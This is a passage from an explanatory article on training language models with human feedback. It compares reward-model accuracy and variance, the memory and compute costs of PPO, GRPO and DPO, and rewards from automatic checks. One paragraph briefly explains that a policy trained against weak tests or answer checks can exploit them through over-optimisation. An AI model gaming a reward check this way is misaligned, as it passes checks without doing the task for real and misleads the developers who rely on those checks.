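| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed reward improved the policy significantly more slowly than the less accurate proxies. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, one proxy worked better than the true reward. After one pass, the correlation with improvement in the true reward was 0.83 for reward variance, −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's responses, and 0.94 for an average of variance and accuracy. These correlations come from only a few reward models, and the negative one is partly due to the compressed reward, which the researchers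 built to be accurate but slow. Accuracy still mattered in longer training, where policies tuned on proxies stopped improving sooner and could get worse.

This makes it harder to choose a pretrained reward model. In a further experiment with public reward models, the best one depended on which policy the researchers were tuning. Tuning with the reward model whose scores varied most produced the largest gain in that model's score, but the model was inaccurate and didn't produce the largest true improvement. A developer can check for low variance before tuning by scoring a few hundred of the policy's responses.

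A narrow spread in reward scores does no harm in best-of-n selection, which uses only the ranking. It also does no harm when a developer uses the reward model to label pairs for DPO, because each label records only which response scored higher.

In a later comparison, Razin and colleagues found that explicit reward models consistently scored the two responses in a pair further apart than implicit rewards did, after adjusting for scale. This suggests that explicit rewards are better suited to reinforcement learning, although the researchers measured the gap on test pairs rather than by tuning policies. The difference matters little to a developer running plain DPO, which never uses its implicit reward in a reinforcement learning stage.

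### Memory, sampling and tuning

PPO usually involves four models: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the value function. GRPO omits the value function, and DPO needs only the policy and the reference policy. The estimates below assume that every model has 8 billion parameters. A model in training needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter for its weights, gradients and optimiser data, while a model used only for inference needs 2. The compute estimates use the common approximation of 2 operations per parameter to process a token and 6 to train on it.

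| Method | Models in training | Models that only run | Memory | Computation per response token, relative to DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy, value function | Reference policy, reward model | 288 GB | 2.5 |
| GRPO | Policy | Reference policy, reward model | 160 GB | 1.5 |
| GRPO with an automatic check | Policy | Reference policy | 144 GB | 1.25 |
| DPO | Policy | Reference policy | 144 GB | 1 |

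These figures leave out the memory needed for intermediate results and for generating text. A developer can save memory by using a smaller reward model, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. DPO can also save memory by computing the reference policy's probabilities once, before training, because the responses it trains on never change. That reduces DPO's total to 128 GB.

By this estimate, the reward model adds only 16 GB to GRPO. Most of PPO's extra memory goes to training the value function, so replacing PPO with a simpler algorithm saves much more memory than removing the reward model. Razin and colleagues chose RLOO over PPO for their experiments because it used substantially fewer resources and gave competitive results.

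The difference in running time is larger than the last column suggests, because a policy has to write each new response one token at a time, while DPO can process all the tokens of a stored response at once. Reinforcement learning also tends to use many more responses. Even the DPO-based version in Swamy and colleagues' experiment generated up to about 12 times as many summaries as the human dataset contained. Rafailov and colleagues trained their 6.9-billion-parameter models with DPO on four A100 GPUs and their 1-billion-parameter models on two smaller A40s.

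Training the reward model is an extra cost, although for a pretrained one somebody else has usually paid it.

DPO has fewer settings to tune than PPO, but its results depend heavily on the KL coefficient and on when training stops. The best checkpoint can come very early, and finding it requires generating and judging responses from several checkpoints, which offsets some of the work DPO saves.

### Rewards from automatic checks

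For some tasks, developers can train a model without a reward model or preference labels. A program can compare the final answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or run code against tests. It then gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The 2026 survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats this approach, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, as an extension of RLHF.

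A correct check doesn't become less reliable as the policy changes, so it avoids the errors that learned reward models make on unfamiliar responses. But a wrong program can pass an incomplete set of tests, and a flawed solution can reach the right number by chance. Training against a weak check can therefore encourage the same kind of over-optimisation as training against a weak reward model.

Automatic checks can also produce rewards with too little variance. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, the variance is $p(1-p)$, which is highest at 50% and close to zero when the policy almost always fails or succeeds. If the policy solves a problem 1% of the time and GRPO samples eight responses, there is a 92% chance that all eight fail. They then have identical rewards, so GRPO has no basis for reinforcing one over another. A reward model that gives partial credit could still distinguish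 between them if its scores were accurate.

DPO can also use automatic checks, by pairing a response that passes with one that fails. An automatic check therefore weakens the case for a learned reward model, but it does not determine whether to use reinforcement learning.

Many qualities have no such check. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a student who asks how to reply to a professor about a late assignment. One response suggests apologising and offering a new deadline, and the other suggests just saying that the student was too busy. People readily prefer the first, but a program has no correct answer to compare it with. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists safety, politeness, tone and creativity among the qualities that are hard to capture in a single correct response.

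Recent work still uses learned reward models for such judgements. Zeng and colleagues' October 2026 overview includes one in the standard RLHF procedure, and Wang and colleagues, who built WorldPM in 2025, consider them indispensable for subjective qualities. Learned reward models may also remain useful where checks exist. When Wang and colleagues tested WorldPM in reinforcement learning, starting the reward model from it helped more with code than with creative writing, but they didn't compare the reward model with running the code.
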